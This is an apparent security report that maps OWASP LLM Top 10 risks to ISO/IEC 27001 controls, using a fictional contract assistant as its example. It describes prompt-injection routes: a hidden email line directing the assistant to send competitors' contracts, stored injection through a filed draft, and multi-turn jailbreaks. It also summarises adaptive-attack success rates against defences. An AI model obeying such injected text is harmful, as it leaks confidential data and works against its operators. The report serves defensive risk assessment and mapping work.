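# Mapping prompt injection, data poisoning and the rest of the OWASP LLM Top 10 onto ISO/IEC 27001:2022 controls

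## What are ISO/IEC 27001 and the OWASP LLM Top 10, and why relate them?

ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintain it jointly, and outside bodies can certify organisations that meet its requirements. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications lists the ten security risks that practitioners rank as most serious in software that relies on large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an online community backed by a non-profit foundation, publishes the list and its other guidance for free.

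A certified organisation has reason to read the standard and the OWASP list together as soon as it starts using an LLM application. Certification is voluntary, and ISO notes that organisations often seek it to reassure customers, partners and regulators. A customer who has heard of prompt injection (text that makes a model depart from its intended instructions) will want to know which of the certified controls deals with it. None of the standard's 93 reference controls names a language model, so the text gives no direct answer. ISO and IEC published the current edition in October 2022, before the rush to build LLM applications, which OWASP (2023) traces to the mass-market chatbots released late that year.

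### How an information security management system works

The auditor certifies an information security management system (ISMS), meaning the policies, risk process, controls and reviews that an organisation uses to protect its information. The certificate covers this system, not any particular product. The system's purpose, according to ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), is to preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so that only the right people can read it, it stays accurate and complete, and it is there when someone needs it. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. They apply to organisations of any type or size, and an organisation that claims conformity cannot exclude any of them.

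The work starts with clause 4.3, which requires the organisation to define and document the scope of its management system. In doing so, it has to consider where its activities depend on those of other organisations. If a firm rents its model from a supplier, its dependence on the supplier's data centre is within scope, even though the data centre itself may not be.

The organisation next assesses its risks under clause 6.1.2. It sets criteria, including how much risk it will accept, and chooses a method consistent enough to make assessments comparable. It then identifies risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the information in scope and names an owner for each. It estimates each risk's consequences and realistic likelihood, uses them to determine a risk level, and compares that level with its criteria to decide what to treat first. The standard prescribes no formula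 and supplies no list of threats, so prompt injection will appear in the risk register only if someone in the organisation thinks of it.

In risk treatment, under clause 6.1.3, the organisation chooses how to treat each risk it has assessed and then determines the controls that treatment needs. It may design these controls itself or take them from any source. It then compares them with Annex A, the standard's own catalogue of controls, to check that it has not overlooked any necessary ones. It is easy to reverse this order by starting from Annex A and working down its list, but an organisation that does so will tend to miss any risk that the catalogue's drafters did not have in mind.

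Annex A lists 93 controls in four themes. The 37 organisational controls, whose numbers begin with A.5, range from policies to supplier relationships. The eight people controls (A.6) include screening and awareness training. The 14 physical controls (A.7) cover areas such as building entry, cabling and equipment, and the 34 technological controls (A.8) include access restriction, logging and secure coding. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, gives guidance on implementing each control.

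An organisation must compare its controls with the 93 in Annex A, but it need not adopt them all, even though the standard's contents page labels the annex "normative". It may leave out a control if it can justify doing so. For example, an organisation that never hires outside developers has no use for A.8.30, on outsourced development. Organisations may also add controls that Annex A lacks, since ISO/IEC state in a note to clause 6.1.3 that the catalogue is not exhaustive. For LLM applications, the freedom to add controls is the more important of the two. If Annex A has no control for a risk, the organisation must still treat that risk and can add its own control to do so.

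The organisation records the choices in the Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it needs, why it needs each one and whether each is in place yet. The statement also justifies leaving out any Annex A control. The organisation then draws up a treatment plan, and the risk owners must approve it and accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after treatment.

Once the management system is in place, the organisation must repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when something significant changes (clause 8.2). A new LLM application that reads confidential documents would very likely count as a significant change. The organisation must also measure how its controls perform, audit itself and report the results to top management (clause 9). An outside certification body checks the whole system. *ISO/IEC 27001 Information Security Management System*, from the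 certification body NSF, describes a three-year cycle with an audit every year and a recertification audit in the third. Because audits are annual and auditors check only a sample, an assistant installed just after one audit may run for a year or longer before anyone outside the firm examines it.

### What goes into an LLM application

The central part of an LLM application is the model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Many firms send text to a supplier's model over the internet instead of training their own. The model's only information about the firm's current business is what the application sends it, so the application must include the relevant material in each request. The space that holds this material is called the context window.

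The model's context window can hold several kinds of text. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about the job and its limits, and the user types a request. The application may also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which it searches an index of the firm's documents, the retrieval store, for passages close in meaning to the request and adds them to the window. The index usually relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that place passages of similar meaning near one another. The application also describes the tools that the model may use, which are functions such as searching a database or sending a message. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, an article for the security company Akamai, adds that the window can also contain user roles, permission models and workflow rules that the user doesn't see.

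The model's output is also text. Some is for a person to read, and some is a request to use a tool. Ordinary code outside the model reads these requests and carries them out. A model that can call tools, and so act on other systems, is an agent.

Prompt injection is possible because all the text in the context window reaches the model through one channel. Database programmers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, where an attacker types a database command into a form that expects a name or a date. They solved it by sending the command and the user's data separately, which keeps the data from being run as a command. Language models have no equivalent, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs, so defences can make a successful attack less likely but can't rule it out. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's LLM project, told the same outlet that three years ago prompt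 injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, something developers could largely avoid with enough care, but that he no longer sees it that way.

### The contract assistant

This report uses a fictional example throughout. A firm with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate gives its staff an assistant that runs on a supplier's model. The assistant reads incoming mail, searches a store of the firm's contracts and can send email.

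Suppose a customer writes to ask when its agreement runs out. The application combines the system prompt, the customer's message and the descriptions of the two tools, and sends them to the supplier's model. The model outputs a request to search the contract store. The application runs the search, adds the passages it finds to the context and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a draft reply and a request to send it, and the application sends it.

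Now suppose the message contains one more line, perhaps in white type on a white background, with an instruction to attach the firm's agreements with three of the customer's competitors. That line reaches the model through the same channel as the developer's instructions. If the model follows it, the firm has emailed confidential contracts to an outsider who needed neither a stolen password nor a bug in the mail server. Security people call this indirect prompt injection because the instruction arrives in content that the model reads, whereas in direct prompt injection the user types it. OWASP described a similar attack in 2023, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, a user asks for a summary of the page, and the model uses its mail plugin to delete the user's emails.

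### How OWASP makes and ranks its list

The list is only three years old. An international team of nearly 500 experts, over 125 of them active contributors, created the first version. They spent a month proposing threats, wrote up 43 and voted to narrow these to ten. OWASP (2024) announced the next edition, the 2025 list, in November 2024. It broadened denial of service into "unbounded consumption" to include unexpected costs, and added entries on leaked system prompts and on weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition 3 August 2026. A month later, OWASP reported more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours.

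Practitioners' judgement decided the earlier editions. In 2026 the project leaders tested the vote against incident data for the first time. They collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and built classifiers to sort them. Of these, 6,639 (about 86%) had enough detail to classify. The vote then counted for about three-quarters of each entry's ranking and the incident data for about one-quarter. The leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is a consensus product, and they thought one noisy year of data should not overrule hundreds of practitioners. The incident data can still move an entry when it differs widely from the vote.

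The vote and the incident record differed most on two entries, in opposite directions. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the ten on raw incident counts, yet it stayed first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the leaders' explanation, which they call the "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record, and it finished seventh, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

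The defence effect is plausible, but the incident data cannot confirm it, because there would be few recorded incidents whether people were blocking the attacks or the attacks were rare. Underreporting is a simpler explanation and probably contributes too, since vulnerability databases mostly collect flaws in published products, and a firm whose private assistant has leaked a contract has little reason to file an entry. The stronger case for ranking prompt injection first is that any application that passes untrusted text to a model is exposed to it, and every tool a developer connects increases what an attacker can gain.

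A firm can use the ranking to decide which risks to examine, but it must still assess their realistic likelihood under clause 6.1.2. Excessive agency, giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its job needs, rose from sixth to third in 2026, with vote and incident data in close agreement. But it may belong at the bottom of the risk register for a firm whose only LLM application summarises press releases and has no tools.

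The table lists the ten risks in their 2026 order, with their numbers in earlier editions and their earlier names where they differ. The last column shows one form each risk could take in the contract assistant.

| 2026 | 2025 | 2023 | In the contract assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | A line in an incoming email redirects the assistant |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | LLM02 | LLM06 | A reply includes another customer's prices |
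| LLM03 Excessive Agency | LLM06 | LLM08 | The assistant can write to any address without approval |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | LLM03 | LLM05 Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The supplier's model, or a component around it, arrives compromised |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM04 | LLM03 Training Data Poisoning | Someone plants a doctored contract in the store |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | LLM10 | LLM04 Model Denial of Service | A flood of long emails runs up the supplier's bill |
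| LLM07 Misinformation | LLM09 | LLM09 Overreliance | The assistant gives a wrong expiry date with full confidence |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | no entry | A sender coaxes out the system prompt and tool descriptions |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | LLM08 | no entry | A search returns passages that the person asking has no right to read |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | LLM05 | LLM02 Insecure Output Handling | A mail program loads a harmful link that the model wrote into a reply |

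Two categories from the 2023 list, Insecure Plugin Design (LLM07) and Model Theft (LLM10), have no row of their own. OWASP now includes cloning a model through excessive queries under Unbounded Consumption.

Only prompt injection has kept its number through all three editions, and eight of the ten entries moved in 2026 alone. LLM05 was supply chain vulnerabilities in 2023, improper output handling in 2025 and poisoning in 2026. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines the 2025 entry as insufficient checking of a model's output before it passes to other software, so that a browser, for example, runs a script that the model wrote. Suppose that the firm's risk register has a line from 2025 that reads "LLM05: treated by secure coding". The developers meant, correctly, that they check and encode the model's output. A colleague using the 2026 list will think the line means that the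 firm has dealt with poisoned data, on which secure coding has little effect.

Old numbers also stay in use. A page by CrowdStrike, a security company, covers version 1.1 of the list, from 2023, and also promotes the company's 2026 threat report. The change from "insecure" to "improper" output handling is a smaller problem, because a reader could mistake one entry for two. Writing the year every time, as in LLM05:2026, avoids most of this confusion.

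OWASP also publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first issued in December 2025. In the 2026 edition, OWASP says the LLM list covers a model that serves as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts on its own, with tools and memory. The contract assistant can send mail, so the firm would want to read both lists.

### A list of risks and a certified process

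OWASP's list describes what can go wrong in an application, with attack scenarios and countermeasures for the people who build it. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for how an organisation identifies its risks, decides what to do about them and checks that it has done so. A certificate is evidence about that process, so a firm could identify prompt injection, reduce the risk in part, have the risk owner accept the remainder and keep its certificate even though a well-crafted email could still manipulate its assistant. A firm with no risk process would not earn a certificate, even if its assistant had no flaws.

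The two also differ in scope and in how they describe risk. One ISMS may cover hundreds of systems, including the contract assistant, while the OWASP entries apply to each LLM application separately. Clause 6.1.2 concerns the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which some OWASP risks fit better than others. A leaked contract is clearly a loss of confidentiality. But if the assistant gives a customer the wrong expiry date, the stored contract is still correct and nobody has read anything they should not have. The firm has to decide whether that counts as a loss of integrity, and defend its decision.

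The firm can still use the OWASP list at two points in the standard's process. In the risk assessment, it can check the entries for risks it might not have thought of. In risk treatment, it can adopt OWASP's countermeasures as controls, since the standard allows controls from any source. For the hidden line in the customer's email, the firm might record in its risk register that text in incoming mail could cause the assistant to send contracts outside the firm, and name the head of the contracts department as risk owner. OWASP's 2023 edition recommends that a person approve privileged operations such as sending email. The firm adopts that as a control, compares its controls with Annex A to see what else it needs, enters the result in the Statement of Applicability and asks the risk owner to accept the remaining risk.

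The leaders of the OWASP list's 2026 edition now advise developers to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool, and instead to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, told ReversingLabs that permissions can set predictable limits on what an unpredictable model can reach. This approach makes the comparison with ISO/IEC 27001 more useful, because access rights and the separation of systems were part of information security long before language models, and Annex A has controls for both.

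The 2026 list leaves open how far those controls go. Its appendix links the ten risks to nine outside frameworks, including the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST and the AI Controls Matrix of the Cloud Security Alliance, but ISO/IEC 27001 is not among them.

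## How is a mapping made, and when is it forced?

A mapping is a claim that an item in one framework is related to an item in another. Anyone with a spreadsheet can make one, but it is hard to use unless the maker states what the relation is. Suppose the firm with the contract assistant finds a crosswalk (a table linking two frameworks) that puts prompt injection next to A.8.3, the control on restricting access to information. The maker might mean that A.8.3 prevents prompt injection, that it limits the damage, that the firm needs it in place before it can do anything else, or only that it is relevant reading for people worried about prompt injection. Each meaning would lead to a different entry in the firm's risk register.

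Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) write in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477) that many existing mappings don't specify how the items they connect are related. Such a mapping saves its users a little searching, but they still have to read both documents to work out the relationship. Scarfone et al. therefore ask mappers to write down some assumptions before they start: who will use the mapping and why, what kinds of item it will connect, which direction it will run in and how complete it is meant to be.

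### Relations between two controls

NIST IR 8477 offers several vocabularies for stating how two items relate. One, borrowed from set theory, treats each item as a set of content and allows five possible relations between two sets. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 27001:2022* (2026) uses this vocabulary to compare the framework's catalogue of security controls with the ISO standard. The examples below come from that document and from NIST's comparison of its Cybersecurity Framework with its Privacy Framework.

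| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Same content, though the words may differ | The two NIST frameworks' items on managing identities and credentials |
| Subset of | B contains everything in A, and more | Clause 6.1.2 on risk assessment (A) and a control requiring a whole risk management programme (B) |
| Superset of | A contains everything in B, and more | Managing physical access to assets (A) and managing physical access to data and devices (B) |
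| Intersects with | They overlap, and each has content the other lacks | Clause 5.3 on roles and authorities (A) and a control on defining everyone's security duties (B) |
| No relationship | No overlap | The heading of clause 4 and any control in the catalogue |

The mapper also gives a rationale, which can be syntactic (comparing the wording), semantic (comparing the meaning) or functional (comparing the results of carrying out the two items). The choice of rationale can change the mapping. For example, one NIST item on credentials refers to "users" and another refers to "individuals". The two only intersect under a syntactic rationale, but they are equal under a semantic one if both words mean the same people in their own documents.

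The Secure Controls Framework adds a strength score to each row. From clause 4 through clause 6.1.2, every subset scores 10, every intersection 5 and every missing relation 0, so in those rows the score adds no information beyond the relation itself. ISO's copyright is a bigger problem, because the document replaces the standard's wording with a note to buy a licensed copy, and readers without one cannot check the mapping judgements.

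### Why a risk and a control need a different relation

Scarfone and colleagues advise that set theory works best when the two sets of items are similar, such as two editions of one standard. Controls in different catalogues are all things an organisation does, so it makes sense to ask whether one contains another. A risk is something that might happen to the organisation, so it is not much use to ask how similar its results are to those of a control. For example, a prompt injection could leak a contract, while implementing A.8.3 reduces the number of people and programs able to open that contract.

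A strict mapper would have to enter "no relationship" for nearly every pair of risk and control, while a lenient one would enter "intersects with" whenever both texts covered the same subject. Leniency is more dangerous because it fills the table with links that readers could mistake for protection.

NIST IR 8477 has another vocabulary that comes closer. Under it, A supports B when applying A, alone or with other measures, helps to achieve B in whole or in part. The mapper can add that A is just one way of achieving B, that A is an integral part of B, or that A must come before B. Because B has to be something to achieve, a mapper would have to restate the risk of prompt injection as a goal, such as "text in incoming mail cannot steer the assistant".

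Even then, "in whole or in part" puts a control that stops an attack in the same category as one that barely slows it. A customer asking about prompt injection wants to know which of the two the firm has. Scarfone and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: someone studying the security risks of a particular technology cannot use their approach to map its components to threats and countermeasures. They allow custom relations where the existing ones don't fit.

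### A test for a risk and a control

A custom relation for this purpose can rest on a thought experiment in four steps.

1. Name the attack route, meaning the chain of events that leads from the attacker to the harm.
2. State what the control asks for, going by its text and not just its title.
3. Suppose that the organisation meets the control perfectly.
4. Ask whether the route is now closed.

"Prompt injection" is too broad to be a route. The hidden line in the customer's email is specific enough: the message enters the context window, the model follows the line and searches the store, and the application emails the competitors' contracts to the customer. Writing out the steps lets a mapper identify the one that a control would interrupt. Assuming perfect compliance in step three separates whether the control could stop the attack at all from whether this firm operates it properly, two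 questions that people often confuse. If the control couldn't stop the attack, audit evidence that the firm operates it properly doesn't help.

A mapping is *clear* if implementing the control well directly reduces the risk. For example, improper output handling (LLM10:2026) occurs when a model writes a script into a reply and a browser-based mail program executes it. Under A.8.28, the firm applies secure coding principles when it develops software. Developers who follow these principles treat the model's text as untrusted and encode it, so the mail program displays the script as text instead of running it.

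A mapping is *partial* if the control closes some routes or limits the damage, but doesn't remove the whole risk. A.8.3 maps partially to the hidden line. If the assistant can open only the contracts of the customer it is answering, it can't send competitors' contracts. But it may still follow the line and tell the customer that the firm agrees to a two-year extension.

A mapping is *forced* if the control and the risk share vocabulary but the firm could fully meet the control without reducing the risk. Mapping the hidden line to A.8.7, which asks for protection against malware, backed by user awareness, is forced in this sense. The line is malicious and arrives by email, as malware often does, but it is a sentence in ordinary English rather than software. A scanner that caught every malicious program would let it through, and awareness training won't help staff notice white text on a white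 background.

The label applies to a control and a route together, so a control that is forced for one route may be useful for another. A.8.7 does nothing about the hidden line, but it could stop a downloaded model file containing malicious code. A firm that finds a new route therefore has to run the test again.

The result can also depend on the organisation's own policies. Under A.8.3, the organisation must restrict access in line with its access control policy. If that policy lets the assistant open the whole contract store, the organisation can comply and the hidden line will still work. Other Annex A controls leave a similar choice to the organisation, so a mapper should record what the result assumes. For example, the mapper could write "partial, if the assistant's access is limited to the sender's contracts" instead of just "partial", so that an auditor can check the condition.

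Some controls are necessary even though they close no route. A.5.9 requires an inventory of information and other assets. A complete inventory would not stop the hidden line, but the firm cannot restrict an assistant it does not know it has. NIST's vocabulary handles this case better than the route test because it lets a mapper record that the inventory must come first. Scarfone and colleagues suggest mapping secondary relations separately from the strongest ones. Doing that here keeps the inventory on record without counting it as a defence against prompt injection.

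The test is only as good as its list of routes, which real cases can improve. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) matches OWASP categories with entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software flaws, across 100 published security advisories. Supply chain (LLM03 in the 2025 list, which the study evidently follows) was the broadest category, with 44 advisories and 37 different pairings. Its most frequent flaws were operating-system command injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run commands on its host machine, with nine cases, and missing authentication, with six.

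A mapper with only the words "supply chain" to go on would probably look at the controls on supplier contracts. The advisories are a reason to look at secure coding and authentication as well. They are less helpful for risks that seldom appear as defects in published code. The sample had no cases of misinformation or system prompt leakage, but that is little evidence of how often either happens.

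### Crosswalks that already exist

A firm can start from a published crosswalk, but these differ in what they connect. OWASP alone has three. The largest, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), was released on 1 September and connects 51 risks from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks. The lists cover agents and data security as well as LLM applications, and OWASP names ISO among the frameworks. OWASP does not state in its announcement which edition of the LLM Top 10 the crosswalk uses or what a link between a risk and a control means. The crosswalk may use an edition older than the 2026 list, which came out in August, because work on a mapping this size could easily have begun before then. Before copying a row, a firm should check the risk's name as well as its number, then run the four steps on it.

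The appendix to the 2026 Top 10 helps less directly because it leaves out ISO/IEC 27001. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* names eight of the appendix's nine frameworks. MITRE ATLAS and MITRE ATT&CK catalogue attackers' techniques and CWE catalogues flaws, so linking an OWASP risk to one of their entries mostly helps to describe the attack. Other frameworks, such as the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, list measures an organisation can take. A firm could use the first group to identify attack routes and the second to find controls.

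The AI Exchange, a separate OWASP guide to AI security, starts from controls. OWASP's *General controls* lists useful standards for each AI control and, for many of them, adds a "gap" note on how far the standard covers that control. The notes range from full coverage to minimal, often with a reason, so they are more informative than a bare link. The lists also refer directly to ISO/IEC 27002, the guidance on Annex A's controls.

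The AI Exchange judges that the ISO 27000 series fully covers the processes of a security programme, but adds that the organisation must consider three AI-specific attack surfaces: attacks during development, attacks through a model's input and conventional attacks on the running system. "Fully" could be misunderstood, because a firm can have all of these processes and still be vulnerable to the hidden line. The note compares one control with another, so a firm that starts from a risk must first establish which AI controls reduce it.

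Outside OWASP, *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, maps the controls it describes to seventeen frameworks. It labels its Annex A control numbers "unverified" because ISO's text is behind a paywall and only secondary summaries were available. The same warning applies to any crosswalk made without access to the standard. A certified firm should own a copy and can check the numbers in an afternoon.

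The compliance publisher TheArtOfService is the only one of these makers to score coverage between these two frameworks. It publishes a score for each direction, in *ISO 27001:2022 vs OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025* and *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025 vs ISO 27001:2022*.

| Crosswalk | What it connects | OWASP edition | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP GenAI crosswalk | 51 risks to controls in 25 frameworks, ISO among them | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement |
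| Appendix to the OWASP Top 10 | Ten risks to nine frameworks, without ISO/IEC 27001 | 2026 | Sets each risk against entries in the frameworks |
| OWASP AI Exchange | AI controls to standards, including ISO/IEC 27002 | Uses its own list of controls | Notes how far a standard covers a control |
| Claude Code handbook | The book's controls to 17 frameworks | Starts from its own controls | Interpretation, with unverified identifiers marked |
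| TheArtOfService | ISO/IEC 27001 items to LLM risks, and the reverse | 2025 | AI-assisted links and a percentage |

### What a coverage percentage measures

TheArtOfService reports 9% coverage when it starts from ISO/IEC 27001 and 62% when it starts from the OWASP list. Starting from ISO/IEC 27001, it counts 95 items in the standard and links nine of them (about 9.5%). Starting from the OWASP list, it regroups the ten risks into eight items and links five of them (62.5%).

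Both figures rest on the same 15 links between controls and risks or groups of risks. The second page lists 17, but two are repeats of A.8.5, on secure authentication. The difference between 9% and 62% therefore comes only from what the publisher divided by and isn't evidence about security.

The regrouping also gives some individual risks controls they otherwise lack. TheArtOfService's first page, which starts from the standard, links no controls to prompt injection. Its second page, which starts from the OWASP list, groups prompt injection with system prompt leakage and links the group to four controls, the same four that the first page links to system prompt leakage alone. Misinformation, unbounded consumption, and vector and embedding weaknesses also gain controls from the risks they are grouped with. As a result, the number of risks with at least one control rises from five out of ten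 on the first page to nine on the second. Data and model poisoning has no control on either page.

The publisher's gap counts are also inconsistent. The first page lists both 80 gaps (95 items minus 15 links) and 86 (95 items minus nine controls with a link). The second lists both zero and three gaps, and it lists 106 items in the standard where the first lists 95. Annex A has 93 controls. Another TheArtOfService page, *ISO/IEC 27400:2022 vs OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*, covers a standard for internet-connected devices and lists 29 gaps among 27 controls.

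The percentages would be misleading even if they were counted correctly. The 9% is roughly the share of the standard's controls that relate to an LLM risk. A.7.12, on cabling security, lowers the figure, but a firm whose cables have no bearing on its assistant has no gap there. If ISO deleted all 14 physical controls, coverage would rise to 9 ÷ 81, or 11%, without making any application safer. TheArtOfService nevertheless describes the unlinked controls as compliance gaps that call for more documentation or compensating controls. A firm that took this literally would write dozens of documents that treat no risk.

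The 62% is the share of groups with at least one link, whatever its quality, so a forced link raises it as much as a control that closes every known route. It also gives each group equal weight, whereas a firm following clause 6.1.2 would weigh its own risks by consequence and likelihood. Neither percentage depends on whether the firm operates the controls.

A count of links doesn't show whether each control addresses the risk it is linked to. On both pages, TheArtOfService connects improper output handling, which was LLM05:2025 and is now LLM10:2026, with A.8.18. Under that control, the organisation is meant to restrict and closely supervise utility programs that can override the normal controls of a system or application, such as a tool that edits a disk directly. If the contract assistant writes a harmful link into a reply, these restrictions would not stop the mail program from loading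 it, because the mail program is not one of those utilities.

The mapping to A.8.18 is strongest for an application that passes a model's output to a command line. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) lists privilege escalation and remote code execution among the possible results of improper output handling. Restricting utilities might then deny the attacker a tool, but only after the attacker's commands had begun to run. The mapping would be partial for that application, and it is forced for the contract assistant. It may have been made because the word "privilege" appears on both sides. Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* maps A.8.18 to access enforcement and least privilege in another control catalogue, which is much closer to what the control requires.

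### Checking a mapping that a language model wrote

TheArtOfService describes its mappings as AI-assisted interpretations, and many other crosswalks probably begin the same way. A language model can fill in a whole table in minutes. *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Voicu, 2026), which the Cloud Security Alliance published from an outside author, is one attempt to measure how far to trust the result. A model sorted 20 controls from the AI Controls Matrix using FAIR-CAM, which classifies controls by what they do, such as preventing a loss, correcting a weakness in other controls or supporting decisions. Voicu then ran five tests on the answers.

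The first compared the model with a human expert. Raw agreement can mislead here. If 60% of controls belong in one category, a program that always picks that category will be right 60% of the time without understanding anything. Voicu used Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 85% of items and chance alone would give 75%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.75), or 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agree only as often as chance would produce.

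The model agreed well with the expert, with a kappa of 0.847. Voicu also reports a higher figure of 0.924 for four raters together, but three of them were runs of the same model, so this figure partly measures the model's agreement with itself. The model broke none of 82 rules about which categories can go together.

The model did worse when a control's wording was a poor guide to its meaning. Voicu wrote eight pairs of controls that share most of their vocabulary but do different jobs, such as assessing a threat and resisting it. The model told only three pairs apart. When Voicu rephrased controls without changing their meaning, about one classification in five changed. Published crosswalks provided an independent answer for 11 controls, which matched the model's for seven. Voicu attributes the four mismatches to ambiguity in the crosswalks' interpretations of the same control, so they are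 not necessarily the model's errors.

This was a small demonstration, with 20 controls, eight pairs and one expert, and it did not involve ISO/IEC 27001. Voicu doesn't name the model, so another might do better. But the demonstration revealed the weakness that produces forced mappings. Voicu gives the example of a control calling for policies on training pipeline security. The subject sounds like prevention, but the control only sets expectations, so a classifier that labels it prevention has confused the policy's subject with its function.

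A firm can use two of these checks on its own crosswalk. Voicu recommends having a qualified analyst independently classify a sample of perhaps 20 to 30 controls, covering every category, and then calculating kappa. The firm should also write some pairs of controls that look alike. "Scan incoming mail for malware" and "scan incoming mail for instructions aimed at the assistant" differ by a few words, but only the second addresses the hidden line. If the model links both to prompt injection with equal confidence, it is probably matching vocabulary. Asking the model to explain its links won't settle this, because it can produce a plausible rationale for every one, as Voicu points out.

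## Which controls address prompt injection?

No control in Annex A stops a model from following an instruction that an attacker has inserted into its input. Several controls limit the consequences, and A.8.27, on secure architecture, can limit them the most. Malware protection and input validation help much less, although they sound more relevant.

### How an injection reaches the model

A language model receives everything in its context window as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes by repeatedly predicting the next one. Suppliers train their models to prioritise the developer's instructions over any in other text, but the models learn this priority from examples, and no separate mechanism enforces it. An injection succeeds when the attacker's text makes the model more likely to produce a response that follows the injected instructions than one that doesn't.

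In a direct injection, the attacker is the user. Suppose the contract assistant's system prompt includes an instruction to keep the directors' employment contracts private, and an employee types a request that poses as an authorised exception. The application adds the request to the context, and the model treats the exception as valid and outputs a search for the contracts. The application then runs the search with the assistant's permissions, which may be wider than the employee's. The attack can take several turns. *Input threats*, in OWASP's AI Exchange, describes agents that refuse on the first turn and comply by the tenth. It calls direct injections "jailbreaks" when they target limits the supplier trained into the model, such as a refusal to give dangerous instructions.

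The hidden line in the customer's email is an indirect injection. Its sender has no account on the assistant, so a stricter login would not keep the line out. The employee using the assistant has done nothing wrong. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 entry also covers instructions in images and audio.

A stored injection is an indirect injection that persists. Suppose the customer puts the line in a draft contract, and an employee files the draft in the contract store. Three weeks later, a colleague asks about renewal terms, the search returns the passage containing the line, and the model reads it together with the question. The email has already passed the mail filter, and the model will read the line again whenever a search returns that passage. The controls on data poisoning cover keeping such documents out of the store.

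### Why the remedy for SQL injection doesn't carry over

Developers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, also called prepared statements. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* explains that the developer fixes the query in advance and leaves placeholders for the data. If an attacker types a command into a field for customer numbers, the database looks for a customer whose number is that text and finds none.

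A model supplier's interface does not offer the same protection, even though developers send the system prompt and the user's message in separate fields. The supplier's software joins the fields into one sequence, with markers between them, before the model processes it. The model is trained to take account of the markers, but the text between them can still sway its output.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C called comparing the two dangerous. The fixes for SQL injection work because a database treats commands and data differently. A language model doesn't make that distinction and only predicts the next token. Detecting attacks, training models to prioritise instructions and marking sections as data are all attempts to add it. David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate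 prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can usually repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make the trick less likely and less harmful. David C adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for an LLM. A firm following clause 6.1.3 would reach the same point if the risk owner refused to accept the residual risk.

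The closest equivalent to a parameterised query is a structure built around the model. CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, turns the user's request into program steps and labels the data that passes through them. Policies then use the labels to restrict where each piece of data may go. A design like this could fix the contract assistant's task in advance as finding the sender's agreement and drafting a reply. The hidden line might still distort the wording of the reply, but it couldn't add a search for the competitors' contracts.

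### How defences hold up against attackers who adapt

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or test cases in which the model does what the attacker wants. The rate depends heavily on whether the test is fixed, meaning it replays known injections, or adaptive, meaning the attacker sees each result and revises the text, as a real attacker would.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks using adaptive attacks. The attacks came from automated search, attacker models trained by trial and error, and a competition with over 500 human participants. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

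Later tests found the same gap. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), the attacker started with an existing injection and had up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 web tasks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tests several defences on a small open model and compares the most successful fixed attack on each with the most successful adaptive one.

| Test | Defence or model | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
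|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Spotlighting, which marks off trusted text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Nasr and colleagues | MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injections | 2% | 96% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
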